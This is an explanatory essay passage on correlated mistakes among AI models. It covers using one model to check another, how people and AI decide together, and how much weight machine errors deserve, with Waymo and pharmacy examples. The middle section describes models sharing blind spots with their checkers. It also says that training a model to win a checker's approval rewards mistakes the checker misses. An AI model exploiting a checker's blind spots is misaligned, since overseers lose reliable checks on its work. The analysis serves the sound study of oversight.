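Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they should agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

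More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models. The researchers also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more when their knowledge differed from that of the weaker models.

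Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues found much the same when they compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

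The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones now available. But in both, the more capable models were more similar to each other, so there is no reason to assume that a newer pair would be more independent checkers.

A company that wants one model to check another should therefore measure what share of the checked model's own mistakes the checker catches. For example, a checker might catch 90% of the bugs that people have planted in test programs but only 60% of the real bugs in the company's programs, because it shares blind spots with the model that writes them. A checker that caught 80% of both would be the better choice, despite its lower test score. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any two checks that tend to miss the same errors.

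A checker also works better when it has information that the first model did not produce. A model that reads only another model's summary is like a bedside scanner reading a barcode that the robot printed. Running the program and looking at the result is a more independent test.

Of the three examples, AI oversight is the least like dispensing. A dispensing robot does not interpret its orders, but an AI model can misread its instructions or question them when they seem wrong. A robot also cannot adapt to the person who checks it, but a model can. If a company trains a model to win a checker's approval, the training rewards mistakes the checker overlooks, so the check can become less effective the longer the company relies on it.

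### When people and AI decide together

Keeping a person involved does not guarantee a better result than using the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations did worst on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones.

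Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who know the task well can tell when to ignore bad advice, while weaker ones overrule correct advice. The first two rows below are examples from the meta-analysis, and the last two are the pharmacy experiments by Lester and Liu and their colleagues.

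| Share of decisions that were right | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Checking tablets (Lester, no confidence chart) | 91% | 79% | 94% |
| Reviewing prescriptions (Liu) | 83% | 93% | 97% |

The tablet experiment fits the pattern, but the Shanghai prescription study does not. In that study, the AI was clearly better than the junior pharmacists, yet the two together did better than the AI alone. The AI rarely missed anything, which may have helped, because the pharmacists mostly had to decide which of its objections to believe.

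Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments published up to June 2023, before most research on language models. A later experiment was consistent with their average result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with a chatbot scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

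These results are a reason to test the combination before relying on it, but they do not justify removing the person. Like a total error count, accuracy does not measure how serious each mistake is. A pharmacist who slightly lowers the combined accuracy by rejecting good advice could still be worth keeping if they also catch the few errors that would kill someone.

### How much weight unfamiliar errors deserve

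Some people argue that the public judges machines too harshly. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus makes the national news, while thousands of human drivers who do the same get a fine in the post. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

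This attitude can lead to deaths. Waymo's own figures suggest that if a city banned the company's cars because of the school buses and average drivers replaced them, there would be about 55 more serious crashes for every 271 million miles driven.

However, losing trust in a machine quickly is sometimes fair. When a machine is nearly always right, users learn very little from one more correct answer, but a mistake can reveal a fault that affects every copy of the machine.

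The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued the opposite in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2025. They said machine errors deserve extra weight because existing safeguards were built for human errors. Society designed those safeguards from long experience of how people go wrong, for example when they are tired or don't know a subject, but AI can make a bizarre mistake on an easy question and give no sign of being unsure.

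Fines work well on human drivers. About 98% of those who received a school-bus violation in Austin did not get a second one, according to FOX 7 Austin. But Waymo's cars all run the same software, and the fleet received 24 violations. Police officers also rely on drivers to understand a raised hand. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

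The second argument is stronger, but it justifies extra weight only for errors that existing checks are worse at catching. Suppose a human error and a machine error would do the same damage, but later checks stop 80% of human errors and only 20% of machine errors. A machine error is then four times as likely to reach someone, so it should count four times as much. If the checks stop both equally well, a machine error should not count for more just because no person would have made it.

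The danger in the San Francisco overdose was that nobody had to count the 38½ tablets, strange as it seems that a robot would pack them without pausing.

When a new machine is introduced, nobody knows how well existing checks catch its errors, so some extra caution is reasonable at first and should fade as evidence comes in. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), although schools were closed for part of that time. If the regulator confirms that the fault is gone, Waymo will have corrected it across its whole fleet, which no fine could do for human drivers.
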